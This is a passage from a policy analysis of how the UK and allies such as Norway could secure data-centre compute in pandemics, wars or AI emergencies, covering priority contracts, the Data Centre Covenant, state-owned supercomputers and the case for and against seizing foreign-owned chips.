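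Official planning is less advanced. In February 2026 a British minister, asked about loss of control, said the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic risk" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), a category for long-term challenges rather than sudden events. In June, five weeks before the attack, Alex Sobel complained in a debate on emergencies that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026)). The government resisted Lord Clement-Jones's later attempt to add one, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). But it has asked for views on a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act (UK Government (2026)). That review could deal with the points the July attack exposed.

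### Getting compute without seizing it

Asking a company for compute is quickest when it agrees with the purpose. The British government already works with the industry, because its 2024 decision to class data centres as critical national infrastructure also covers cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google (DSIT, 2024). A request is less dependable in a war, because the AI laboratory might object to a military use and the US government could order the cloud company to put American defence work first.

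Britain and Norway could also ask for compute through Washington. Both have security-of-supply arrangements with the Pentagon, under which each side can ask the other to give its defence orders priority. The arrangements are not binding, but an American company would find it easier to displace a customer if its own government wanted it to.

Buying capacity costs the host state little more than requisitioning it, because the state would owe a fair rent in either case. The difficulty is finding available chips, since large customers often book them for years. A cloud company might have to break a contract to serve a ministry, so it could prefer a formal order, which would help protect it from the customer's claim for damages.

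A priority clause deals with that problem in advance by giving the ministry the right to use, say, 5,000 chips at a week's notice in return for a yearly fee. At 10 per cent of the normal rent, the fee would be about $13 million a year. The contract should fix the price, allow rehearsals, and require the cloud company to warn its other customers that they might have to move. It should also state what happens if the US government forbids the company to help, because the ministry would need the chips most then.

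**State-owned compute**, if there is enough of it, removes the need for seizure. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly what the pandemic scenario requires. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) lists new medicines and national resilience among the reasons for building more. Olivia, Norway's research supercomputer, started with only about 300 such chips, so Norway's health agencies would need outside compute much sooner. State ownership helps less in the war scenario, which begins with the destruction of the state's own machines.

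### The Data Centre Covenant

Britain took a step towards priority access on 28 October 2026, when Chancellor John Healey announced the Data Centre Covenant in his Budget. Operators that meet five tests can get help with grid connections if ministers consider their site "strategic". Healey said he wanted to keep in Britain the sensitive data that public services and the armed forces use (CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*).

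Under the security test, operators should provide secure compute for the National Health Service and other public services, and share information with the government, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). They should also take part in exercises on prioritising essential services (ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant*). The stated reason, which is closely related to requisition, is that domestic data centres would give Britain "more options to protect our national interests if global compute supply becomes constrained", according to a passage quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026).

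The offer is attractive because power is scarce. Data centres account for about 73 gigawatts of the queue for grid connections, while Britain's peak demand in 2025 was around 45 gigawatts. An operator facing a wait into the 2030s might readily promise the health service some computing time.

But the Covenant is policy, not law, and the government has not yet defined "strategic". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) notes that the Covenant does not explain who will check the promises or how they will be enforced. The government also has less bargaining power once it has delivered the connection.

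A promise of priority is also weaker at a site with several owners. The developer seeking the grid connection may be the local firm, which owns the building but not the chips. Unless its lease binds the US cloud company to the same promise, a ministry could have priority at the data centre but no right to use its servers.

The government could correct both faults by adapting a proposal from Ofgem, the energy regulator. To discourage speculative projects, Ofgem wants large data centres to lodge a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they dropped out. At the same rates, a deposit for emergency access would be between £10 million and £31 million for the hypothetical site's 43 MW. The cloud company would have a reason to help pay it, because it could not get the power otherwise.

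### Why an ally might seize, and why it might not

The case for expecting seizure starts with necessity. A government that has lost its own computers in a war won't care much about its reputation among investors. The chips are on its territory, its soldiers can reach them the same day, and a minister can sign the order without waiting for the American owner's approval. Governments have seized property from friendly countries before, including Norwegian ships and Swedish masks.

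The cloud company might also cooperate in a seizure. It could ask for an order so that it could drop other customers without breaking its contracts, then run the site for the ministry itself. This may be the most likely form of requisition, and it would resemble a government contract much more than the battleship seizures of 1914.

A host state might decide against seizure because of what it would lose. If the American companies withdrew, a ministry might hold 20,000 chips that it could not use for weeks, during a war in which that delay mattered. The host also depends on the United States for replacement chips and much of its defence. Britain wants foreign investment in data centres too, and private commitments since July 2024 total £45 billion, according to Mondaq. The government estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its existing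 data centres. A hostile seizure would put foreign investment at risk to gain one site.

A host state also usually has easier options than seizure. A health agency can rent chips during a pandemic, and in an AI emergency a laboratory can normally stop its own model faster than officials can locate the data centre running it.

The two cases differ on a few facts, including whether the company has refused and whether the US government supports its refusal. The supplier's power to cut off the host hardly matters if the US and host governments want the chips used for the same war, but it may matter more than anything in the host's statutes if they disagree about the war.

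A host state's decision would also depend on whether it can run the site alone. A ministry that has rehearsed with its own software on similar servers can make a credible threat to seize the site and may never have to carry it out. Without that rehearsal, the cloud company would know that the ministry could not use the machines it was threatening to take.

The emergencies also differ in how long they last. In a two-week shortage, whoever already has a contract has the advantage, because a requisitioned site might not be ready before the need has passed. In a war likely to last years, the ministry could spend a month replacing the software, and an American refusal would do it much less harm.
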